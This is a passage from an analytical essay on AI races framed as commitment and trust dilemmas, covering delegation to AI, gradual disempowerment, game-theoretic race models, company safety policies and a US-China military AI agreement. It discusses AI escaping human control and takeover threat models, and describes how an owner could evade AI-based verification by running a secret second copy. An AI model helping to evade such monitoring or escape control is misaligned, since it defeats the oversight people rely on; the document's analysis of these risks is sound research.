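Rivals can harm themselves without going to war by handing more and more decisions to AI. A company might let AI write its code, then choose its experiments, then set its research budget. An army might let AI sort its intelligence, then rank targets, then order strikes. In a race to delegate, each side delegates more than it would like because it fears its rival. This is a commitment problem if a side would still delegate after its rival had reliably agreed not to. If it delegates only because it doubts its rival, honest AI might help.

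### Why delegation is easier to start than to stop

The most pressing reason to delegate is speed. A committee may need days to reach a decision, while AI could complete the same discussion in seconds. This difference matters most in a military crisis because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, automated warfare leaves people less time to decide. AI can also do much of the work for less money, so where it also makes better decisions, a side that keeps people in charge spends more and gets worse results.

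However, AI's judgement is uneven. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that systems short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively and could be manipulated by adversaries. A side under pressure may accept such errors to move faster.

Taking decisions back from AI is harder. The economist Brian Arthur showed that a widely used technology can stay dominant even when a better one exists, because people have learned to use it, benefit from using what others use and can buy it cheaply. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies lock-in to people who rely on AI. Each may have good reason to delegate more, but without shared norms about checking AI output, the standards of knowledge that everyone depends on decline. Hila writes about individual users, but organisations face a similar difficulty. One that has dismissed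 its analysts and rebuilt its procedures around AI can't quickly return to its old way of working, and if it tries alone, it becomes slower than its rivals.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that steps like these could eventually cause people to lose control of their civilisation, even if no AI system plotted against anyone and each system did what its designers intended.

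Their argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Economies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and share things. If AI can do all this better or more cheaply, managers and officials come under pressure to involve fewer people, and competitors displace those who resist. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil, are a partial precedent.

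Losses in one part of society also make it harder to resist losses elsewhere. For example, citizens could in principle use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors think these losses would be global and permanent, and could end in human extinction. They propose some ways to slow the process but think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

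This is also a commitment problem within each country. A government or company can promise people a share of what AI produces, much as a rising state can promise its rival generous terms. Today people can punish a broken promise, for example by going on strike. Once AI does their work, a strike achieves nothing, so the promise is least reliable when people most depend on it. An honest AI could warn them of this, but the warning would not give them a way to enforce the promise.

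### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Suppose two rivals each choose once, at the same time, between keeping people in control and delegating. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs might look like this:

| | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

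If B keeps human control, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping control too. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping control. A therefore delegates regardless of what it expects B to do. B reasons in the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Honest talk doesn't change this, because if B's AI truthfully announced that B would keep human control, A would learn only that delegating would get it 4 instead of 1. Any agreement to keep human control would fail because both sides would gain by breaking it, and both know that.

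With slightly different payoffs, the race is a trust dilemma:

| | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side that delegates alone now gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both sides kept human control. But delegating is safer, since it brings at least 2, whereas a side that keeps control while the other delegates gets 0. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping control. Keeping control is worth 4p to A, and delegating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so A keeps control if p is at least 2/3. There is no commitment problem here, because neither side would gain by breaking an agreement that it expected the other to keep.

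Such an agreement can still fail if each side doubts the other. Suppose both sides actually have these payoffs, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other would delegate no matter what. Then p is at most 0.6, so both delegate and get 2 instead of 4. This failure comes from private information, and it would disappear if each side could show the other its actual payoffs.

Ordinary promises may not be enough to show this. A side that has decided to delegate gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival delegates, so it also benefits from convincing its rival that it will hold back. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises in games of this kind may therefore carry no information. A truthful AI could make the promise only if it believed its owner would keep it. If B knew that A's AI was truthful and well informed, the AI's assurance could raise p above 2/3.

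Both games also show why delegation is hard to undo. Once both sides have delegated, a side that returns to human control on its own drops to a payoff of 0. If both return together, each gains 2. But if each would have to spend more than 2 on rebuilding human control, even a perfectly reliable agreement to return would no longer be worth making. All this assumes that each side chooses only once. If rivals meet repeatedly and can detect broken promises, restraint becomes possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

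### The case for a trust dilemma

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be disastrous. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should build it only if it expects a rival to do so.

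In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table makes sense as a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

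Another of their examples requires much more trust. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. Even if it saw no benefit in winning, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would not build one before it held back. The difference between 1 in 9 and 90% comes entirely from how bad racing is compared with the alternatives, which nobody knows precisely.

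The argument also fits superintelligence better than delegation. Katzke and Futerman expect that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work because it would need enormous data centres. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since military and civilian uses look alike and both will be widespread. Most delegation belongs to that general category. The satellite images that can reveal a data centre can't show whether an officer thought about an AI's recommendation before approving it.

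### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much harm would make restraint rational. In the model, two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes human control, which harms both states equally. Pausing removes that risk but makes a state slower. C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of a safe victory, so C = 2 means the harm is twice the benefit.

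Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. The model's formulas then give these results:

| Harm from a catastrophe (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race, though both would do better if both paused |
| From 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it is confident enough that the other will |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

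The middle row describes a trust dilemma, in which a state pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. It must be about 79% sure at C = 2, but only about 20% sure at C = 5. Greater uncertainty about who would win also favors pausing. If the parameter that measures this uncertainty doubles, both states pause whenever C is above 2.2, whatever each expects the other to do.

A clear lead can make assurances useless. This can happen when one state's lead is slightly larger than the advantage its rival could gain by racing, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and racing adds 0.15, the leader pauses because it will still win 62% of the time. The laggard races because that is its best chance of catching up. It would race even if it fully believed the leader's promise to pause, so better information about the leader's intentions would not help.

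Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher. Their evidence includes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of these steps date from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has since become more hostile to international rules. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers try other estimates of the danger.

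For everyday delegation, C is probably much lower than for superintelligence, because nobody expects a single step, such as one more ministry letting AI draft its budget, to end civilisation. If the damage builds up through thousands of such steps, each decision-maker may correctly judge that its own step adds little. In the model, low values of C lead to a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals may therefore be playing different games over different decisions, depending on whether a side would delegate even if it were certain that its rival would not. An AI company would probably let AI write most of its code even then, because that saves time and money. A government that was sure its rival kept people in charge of nuclear weapons would have much less reason to automate its own launch decisions, so assurances can do more to discourage delegation there than in coding.

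Beliefs matter as much as payoffs in a trust dilemma, so a mistaken belief that a race is under way can start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story that China is racing has been promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. But if the story spreads, China may feel that it has to race.

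### Firms that race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms in the model, being first to build AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the research from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

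In a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose being first with a safe system is worth 1 to a firm, and a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for every firm, whoever caused it. If the first system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, being first is worth 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. A firm without rivals would not build it. But if another firm is certain to build it, staying out is worth −1.5, so trying to be first is better.

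In this example, each firm would stop if it trusted the others enough to stop too. If all firms in the race are equally likely to win, a firm with one rival needs to be about 40% sure that the rival will stay out, while a firm with nine rivals needs to be about 89% sure of each of them. Ten firms may therefore keep racing in a situation where two could easily trust each other enough to stop.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer pace, because its competitors then slow down too. This result is more hopeful than the simple prisoner's dilemma. But the firm still has to make its commitment credible, because once its competitors slowed down, it might do better by speeding up again if it were free to do so.

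In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can afford to spend on safety as well as speed. A cautious public project could also encourage private firms to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita adds in UChicago Harris that firms may sincerely want regulation for selfish reasons, since common rules would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

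### Safety policies with an exit

Some AI companies' safety policies depend partly on what other developers do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others in the industry adopt similar ones.

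Anthropic's policy at that time also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Such clauses make sense in a trust dilemma. But one careless developer, even one that never adopted a safety policy, can release all the others from their restraint. OpenAI's conditions limit this danger, since its rivals would at least learn of the change and OpenAI would not drop to the lowest standard in the industry.

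Katzke and Futerman observe that one side's credible promise to cooperate if the other does would be enough to get the other to cooperate. The companies' clauses specify when a company may stop protecting people, but they do not bind it to keep protecting them as long as its rivals do. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In November 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement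 and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

China's language was broader. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of an earlier summit in September called for keeping AI "always under human control". In Shenzhen, Xi again urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, meanwhile, opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI.

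Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two governments did agree at the September summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). That could help them contain an accident, but it would not show either government whether humans or AI were making the other's decisions.

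Bessent's wording is vague. He spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, which may exclude a drone strike or a cyberattack. A person who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour could also count as "involved". The agreement may have been easy to reach because neither president wants a machine to start a war, whatever the other does. In that case, both would keep control of the decision to start one even without a deal. Competitive pressure to delegate is probably strongest for smaller, faster decisions, such as how to respond to a cyberattack, which the agreement covers least clearly.

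### Would good advice be enough?

AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control gradually if their AI systems were well aligned with them. In an online exchange with Kulveit and some of his co-authors, he argued that people would ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead. If the answer was that everyone would lose power, they would choose something else. This would require no public spirit or coordination, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power. They could let AI make nearly all the decisions as long as they kept the right to decide how to use the proceeds.

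Greenblatt did not think this would solve everything. He worried that a few people could use AI to seize power, and he accepted that advice might not be enough for problems that require coordination. A race to delegate is one of those problems. In the prisoner's dilemma above, even a perfectly honest and intelligent adviser would tell each side to delegate.

One of the disempowerment authors replied with an example of two competing teams. Both ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but one adds the condition that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the team without the condition wins, and its people no longer hold power. Greenblatt asked why both teams could not survive.

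The danger of falling behind depends largely on whether the faster team can take the slower team's resources. Suppose two teams start out equal, and keeping people in charge reduces one team's growth from 3% a month to 2%. After ten years, the slower team still has about 24% of their combined resources. If the law or a strong defence protects it, its members may live well. If the faster team can take what it wants, a lead of three to one may be enough to destroy the slower team. Even with protection, the slower team's share falls to about 3% after thirty years, so it would have little influence over anything the two teams decided together.

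Others in the exchange doubted that people would act on good advice. One author argued that even presidents and chief executives often serve the institutions they lead more than they direct them. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. Chávez imposed the controls anyway. An honest AI adviser might not have persuaded him either.

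Another disempowerment author granted that aligned AI might help people find a way out, and thought the main question was how much they would have to give up to coordinate. They might be fine if it was little, but might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it was a lot.

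## Does honesty leave commitment problems untouched?

Truthful AI seems useless in the two-period example, where the riser could not bind itself to share tomorrow's prize. If the decliner asks the riser's AI whether the riser will hand over half of that prize, the honest answer is no, because the riser could get 0.7 by fighting instead. The decliner therefore attacks as before.

But the example assumes that the rising side grows stronger whatever anyone does. Many shifts in power begin with a decision, such as ordering missiles or building a data centre. A rival that learns of the decision in time can threaten to respond, so honesty may affect whether the commitment problem arises.

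### Deterring a build-up

Debs and Monteiro's model starts from the fact that military investments take time to produce results. A state may need many years to build a nuclear weapon. If stronger states can see the programme, they can attack before it finishes, and a state that expects such an attack will not start the programme. Kocher concludes from this in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that when rivals can fully observe such investments, the commitment problem never leads to war.

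Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.8, and a war today decides both prizes and reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. In peace they divide each prize in proportion to their chances of winning. The weaker state can spend 0.1 today on arms that raise its chance of winning a war tomorrow from 0.2 to 0.9. Each cell gives the weaker state's payoff first.

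| | Stronger state waits | Stronger state attacks today |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state does not arm | 0.4, 1.6 | 0.2, 1.4 |
| Weaker state arms | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.1, 1.4 |

If the stronger state can see what the weaker one has done, it attacks only if the weaker state is arming. Arming would then give the weaker state 0.1 instead of 0.4, so it does not arm and there is no war.

If the stronger state can't see whether the weaker state has armed, it has no safe policy. The weaker state would arm if it expected its rival to wait, but not if it expected an attack. In equilibrium, the weaker state arms with probability 2/7 and the stronger state attacks with probability 6/7, so in five of every seven wars the target has not armed.

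These numbers are invented and make war far too common, but the pattern matches Debs and Monteiro's model. War requires uncertainty about the investment, and a state that has not invested can still be attacked. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A comment under Kocher's post quotes an objection from the political scientist David Lake, who saw little uncertainty in that case because everyone in the Bush administration and nearly everyone outside it was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. This is a fair criticism of the model, but a government that is wrongly certain, like one that is unsure, does not know the truth about the other state's weapons program.

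Truthful AI could therefore prevent some wars that look like pure commitment problems, even without exposing every programme. Suppose the weaker state's AI would reveal arming with probability s, and the stronger state attacks only if arming is revealed. Arming is then worth 1 − 0.9s, which falls below 0.4, the value of not arming, once s is above 2/3. The weaker state then does not arm, and the stronger state does not attack. At s = 1/2, however, war still breaks out about 69% of the time.

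Kocher thought the argument should calm fears of an American preventive war against China, since the most likely Chinese build-up was an ocean-going navy, which would take decades to build and be easy to see. This is only partly true of advanced AI. A huge data centre takes a long time to build and shows up on satellite images, but a better training method is invisible from outside and may produce gains within weeks. Honest AI would help most with revealing such methods, if its owner let it disclose them.

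### Giving up power in advance

A rising state could also reassure its rival by weakening itself. Chadefaux (2011, *Bargaining over power*) asks why it would not do so if the alternative is a war that harms both sides. In his model, two fully informed states bargain over both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. Every equilibrium of the model is peaceful, however large or rapid the coming shift in power.

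In the two-period example, the decliner attacked because its chance of winning would fall to 0.1. Suppose the riser scraps enough weapons today that the chance falls only to 0.2, and hands over all of today's prize. Peace is then worth 1.4 to the decliner, the same as war. The riser gets 0.6, three times what it would get by fighting. The decliner does not have to trust a promise about tomorrow, because the weapons are already gone.

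States have made such concessions. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held back the fast-growing American fleet and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After 1945, France and West Germany put their coal and steel, the raw materials of war, under a joint authority. This let the German economy grow while giving France early warning of any German rearmament.

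Chadefaux's result assumes that both sides know how much power the rising state has given up. A government that agreed to scrap a tenth of its AI chips might scrap old ones and hide new ones. If its rival trusted an AI that had access to complete inventories, the AI could confirm that the concession was real. Honesty would let a state that wanted to disarm show its rival that it had done so, though it would not create the incentive to disarm.

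Some kinds of power are impossible to hand over. A laboratory can't unlearn a training method any more than an army can give away its experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets work mainly in combination with material ones. If power is the square root of the product of material strength and know-how, a state that has doubled its know-how can cancel the gain by halving its material strength. Similarly, a laboratory with a better algorithm could offset its advantage by giving up some of the chips that would run it.

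A capability that comes all at once is harder to trade. Chadefaux gives the example of a first nuclear weapon. The rising state can't give up half of it, so it must either concede too little to satisfy its rival or concede so much that it has reason to fear an attack itself. A decisive advantage in AI might pose the same difficulty.

### When growth itself brings power

Debs and Monteiro's argument and Chadefaux's both work best when a state can prosper without building up its military. Debs and Monteiro think it usually can. In the 1980s, Japan and West Germany grew quickly, but neither built a powerful military, and the United States never treated their growth as a threat to its security.

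AI makes it harder to separate power from wealth. The same models and chips earn money, speed up research and serve the armed forces, so a country may gain power without ever deciding to arm, and its AI would then have no such decision to reveal. A rival would find it hard to threaten war over a successful software industry. The country would also have to give up wealth to give up power. Chadefaux doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

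In a version of his model where wealth and power are the same thing, war becomes possible again if one side values the future more than the other. A declining state that cares about the future wants a large concession now, before its position gets worse. A patient rising state would agree, because its growing strength would later make up for the concession, but one that cares mostly about the present refuses. A start-up that must show its investors results this year is in the same position as the impatient rising state.

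Third parties make commitment problems harder to solve. If OpenAI gave up computing power to reassure Anthropic, it would also become weaker against Google, and might decide that the reassurance was not worth it. Domestic politics can also discourage concessions. In 1930, the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a treaty limiting his country's navy. Many right-wing politicians and army officers considered this treason, and he was the target of an assassination attempt. A leader who survives may still lose office to someone who never meant to keep the deal, and an honest AI that reports the current government's intentions cannot bind its successor.

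The threat that deters a build-up must also be credible. In the arming example, suppose war reduced each side's payoff by 0.8 instead of 0.2. The stronger state would then get 0.8 by attacking and 0.9 by letting its rival arm, so the weaker state would arm openly. There would be no war, but the stronger state's payoff would fall from 1.6 to 0.9, and better information would not prevent this. Nuclear weapons make Fearon doubt that an AI race would end in war, but they also make it harder to deter a rival from racing.

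### How soon must a rival notice?

Companies can't lawfully attack each other's data centres, but they can threaten to start racing again. Governments that would never go to war over AI can make the same threat.

Suppose two rivals play the first delegation game over many rounds. In each round, each side gets 3 if both keep human control and 1 if both delegate. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side promises to keep human control as long as the other does, and to delegate forever once it learns of any cheating. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one. Let L be the detection lag, the number of rounds between the first broken promise and the other side's learning of it.

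A cheat gets 4 for L rounds and 1 in every round after that. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones counting for less, this comes to

4 × (1 − d^L) + 1 × d^L = 4 − 3d^L

Keeping the promise is worth 3 a round. The pact therefore holds if d^L is at least 1/3.

If d is 0.9, d^10 is about 0.35 and d^11 about 0.31, so the other side must notice cheating within 10 rounds. If d is 0.8, it has only 4 rounds. A side may give little weight to later rounds, and so have a low d, because it is impatient or because it thinks the race may soon be over. Cheating therefore has to be detected sooner when AI progress is fast.

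An unpredictable lag deters cheating better than a fixed lag of the same average length. If the other side has the same chance of discovering the cheating in every round, then at d = 0.9 a chance of 1 in 18 is enough to deter it, even though the average lag is 18 rounds. This is because a cheat loses more from the chance of early discovery than it gains from the chance of late discovery. Irregular questions to a truthful AI could therefore deter cheating even if most of them revealed none.

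This depends on retaliation still hurting the cheat when it comes. Suppose five rounds of secret delegation give the cheat a permanent lead and a payoff of 4 in every later round. If the other side needs five rounds or more to notice, cheating yields more than keeping the promise in every round, so no amount of patience makes the promise worth keeping. The other side has to learn of the cheating within four rounds, while it can still prevent the lead.

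Honest AI could greatly shorten the lag in detecting cheating. The parties could agree that each side's AI will answer a fixed question every week, such as whether it knows of any project outside the agreed limits. An AI that had helped plan the cheating could reveal it before it began. The owner might respond by hiding the project from its AI, but where AI does most of the research, a secret project without AI would be slow. The owner would do better to run a second copy of the AI in secret, because the first could then honestly say that it knew of no such project.

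### Reports on safety and reports on progress

Monitoring also has to cover the behavior that matters. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It includes no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that the accord would not slow a race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting laboratories to work harder on safety.

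Gan models three laboratories in the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If every laboratory must use a quarter of its computing power for safety, but there is no limit on speed, the chance falls only to about 54%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario and are not estimates, so the comparison between the three cases is more informative than the figures themselves.

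A different kind of openness works much better in the model. If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common limit without anyone enforcing it. Publication would remove the reward for cheating rather than expose it. But this requires far more than not lying. Laboratories would have to give away what they now guard most closely, and foreign rivals could read it too.

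### The lesson of cartels

Firms that fix prices have long faced the detection problem. Each member of a cartel gains by undercutting the others while they keep their prices high. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main threat to a cartel is the secret price cut, since the other members can match an open one at once. When the cut is secret, they see only that they have lost customers, which may be bad luck. Stigler observed that governments help cartels by opening sealed bids in public, because every member then sees who bid too low.

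Denmark ran into this problem in 1993, when its competition authority tried to encourage competition by publishing the prices that makers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged. Within a year, prices had risen by 15 to 20%, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the figures had probably helped the firms coordinate.

In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, firms see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price means that someone has sold too much or that demand is weak. If they overlooked every low price, cheating would be profitable, so they start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level and return to cooperation after a fixed time. This threat stops anyone from cheating. Price wars still break out when demand is weak, and the firms must go through with them even though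 they know that nobody has cheated.

An AI pact could break down in the same way. Suppose two laboratories have agreed to limit their computing power and one releases a surprisingly good model. That laboratory may have had a clever idea or broken the limit. If an AI that both trusted could tell them which, they would not have to punish each other for good ideas. Regulators would have to make sure the same AI was not also helping the laboratories fix prices.

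### Nobody wants to stop first

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In a joint session with Hassabis, Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed down. *Racing to Ruin*, written by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in August 2026, quotes both men and examines why two firms that would rather stop together might fail to do so.

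Amodei was talking about foreign adversaries. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, a problem he was "very confident that we can work out", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Experts Nolan interviewed in July were less hopeful about companies. They said that no single firm could credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories wanted someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

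In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster may end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one firm is still developing the technology.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm continues while development raises its profits faster than it raises the danger. In one example, development increases the profits of two evenly matched firms at a rate of 0.8 a year, partly by taking business from the rival. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see it and stop too, because continuing would not be worth the danger even against a rival that had stopped.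 In any equilibrium, development therefore ends by 3.5 years. It also lasts at least about 1.9 years, which is when a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

With full and instant information, competition makes the firms go further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. They don't need a treaty to stop, because if one firm stops, the other has reason to stop too.

### Slow news

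The limit can disappear if news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first loses business while its rival carries on, and the rival may still cause a disaster in the meantime.

In a second example, the disaster rate is 1 a year, so two racing firms can expect to last about a year. If both stop now, each gets a present value of 10 times its current annual profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 1.18 times that profit, and a firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets 0.74 times. When the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice, stopping first is worth less than racing until disaster, so racing forever is an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. This is the worst equilibrium, and two firms that expect each other to stop may still do so.

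When the average delay is below 15 years, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. The limit is this long, even for firms that expect a disaster within a year, because they gain so much if both stop that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time is worth taking. Each firm would still rather stop second, so the race may continue past the point at which both should have stopped. When the delay is short, the expected overshoot is about as long as the delay.

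### Three levels of trust

So far each firm has known that the other would stop under the right conditions. *Racing to Ruin* then supposes that the rival may be a firm that would never stop. The table gives a firm's payoffs in the second example when news takes two years on average to arrive. In the first two rows, a willing rival stops today as planned. In the last two, it waits until it sees the other firm stop.

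| What the firm does | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops today as planned | 10 | 0.74 |
| Waits for news that the rival has stopped | 5.5 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, hoping the rival will follow | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| Races forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Compared with waiting, stopping as planned leaves a firm about 4.5 better off if its rival is willing to stop, and 0.44 worse off if the rival isn't. So a firm should stop only if it thinks there is at least a 9% chance that its rival is willing. Below that level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop.

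If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing at between 9% and about 17%, the firms can stop together if each expects it, but they can also race forever because neither will go first. Above about 17%, stopping first is worth the risk, and no equilibrium makes endless racing certain. At 50%, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%. The required levels of trust are so low because racing is nearly suicidal in this example.

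### Why faster detection can hurt

If firms learn sooner what their rivals have done, stopping first becomes safer because the rival will respond sooner. But waiting for proof that the rival has stopped also becomes less dangerous, and a plan to stop together fails if each firm prefers to wait.

Suppose each firm thinks there is a little over an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms can stop together immediately. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is too tempting, and the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it is below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first, which gives willing firms a chance to avoid disaster. Even instant detection would leave a risk of up to 30% that two willing firms race forever. If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing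 is below about 5%, no speed of detection helps.

In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as an argument for "trust, but verify" and also explained that faster detection can backfire. The order of those words matters for truthful AI, because an AI that reports only what its owner has done speeds up detection, which may do harm where trust is low. An AI that can also show that its owner is willing to stop raises trust, and in the model more trust never makes stopping harder. But willingness, like resolve, is harder to establish than past actions.

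The model leaves out one kind of broken promise because a firm that has stopped can't secretly start again. In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms can move, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is high enough, the firms keep to a safe pace without any agreement. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium, even though each firm can see exactly what the other is doing. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

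### Which commitment problems does honesty ease?

The table starts with the problems that honest AI would ease most. It assumes that rivals know the AI is honest and that its owner keeps it well informed.

| Commitment problem | Does honesty ease it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rival may arm in secret | Largely | A credible threat deters build-ups if enough of them come to light in time |
| A party to a pact may cheat in secret | Largely | Retaliation comes soon enough to make cheating unprofitable |
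| A pact may collapse after a false alarm | Largely | The AI can distinguish cheating from luck or a clever idea |
| A rising side may need to give up power | Partly | The AI can confirm the concession, but the riser must still find it worthwhile |
| Each side may wait for the other to stop | Partly | More trust helps, but faster detection alone can make things worse |
| Cheating may bring a lead that nobody can undo | Only with early warning | Retaliation comes too late once the lead exists |
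| New leaders may abandon a promise | Hardly | Today's leaders may sincerely promise what their successors will not do |
| Ordinary growth may shift power | No | Nobody has decided to arm, so there is nothing to reveal or deter |
| A rival may be too dangerous to punish | No | It can break its promise openly |
| Racing may pay whatever the other side does, with no later rounds in which to retaliate | No | Each side would race even if it were certain that the other would not |

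## What could make a promise of restraint hold?

Companies could sign a contract to slow down, with damages owed by any company that sped up again, but a court will not enforce the contract if it breaks competition law. States can lawfully agree to slow down, but no court can force them to comply.

### Can companies lawfully agree to slow down?

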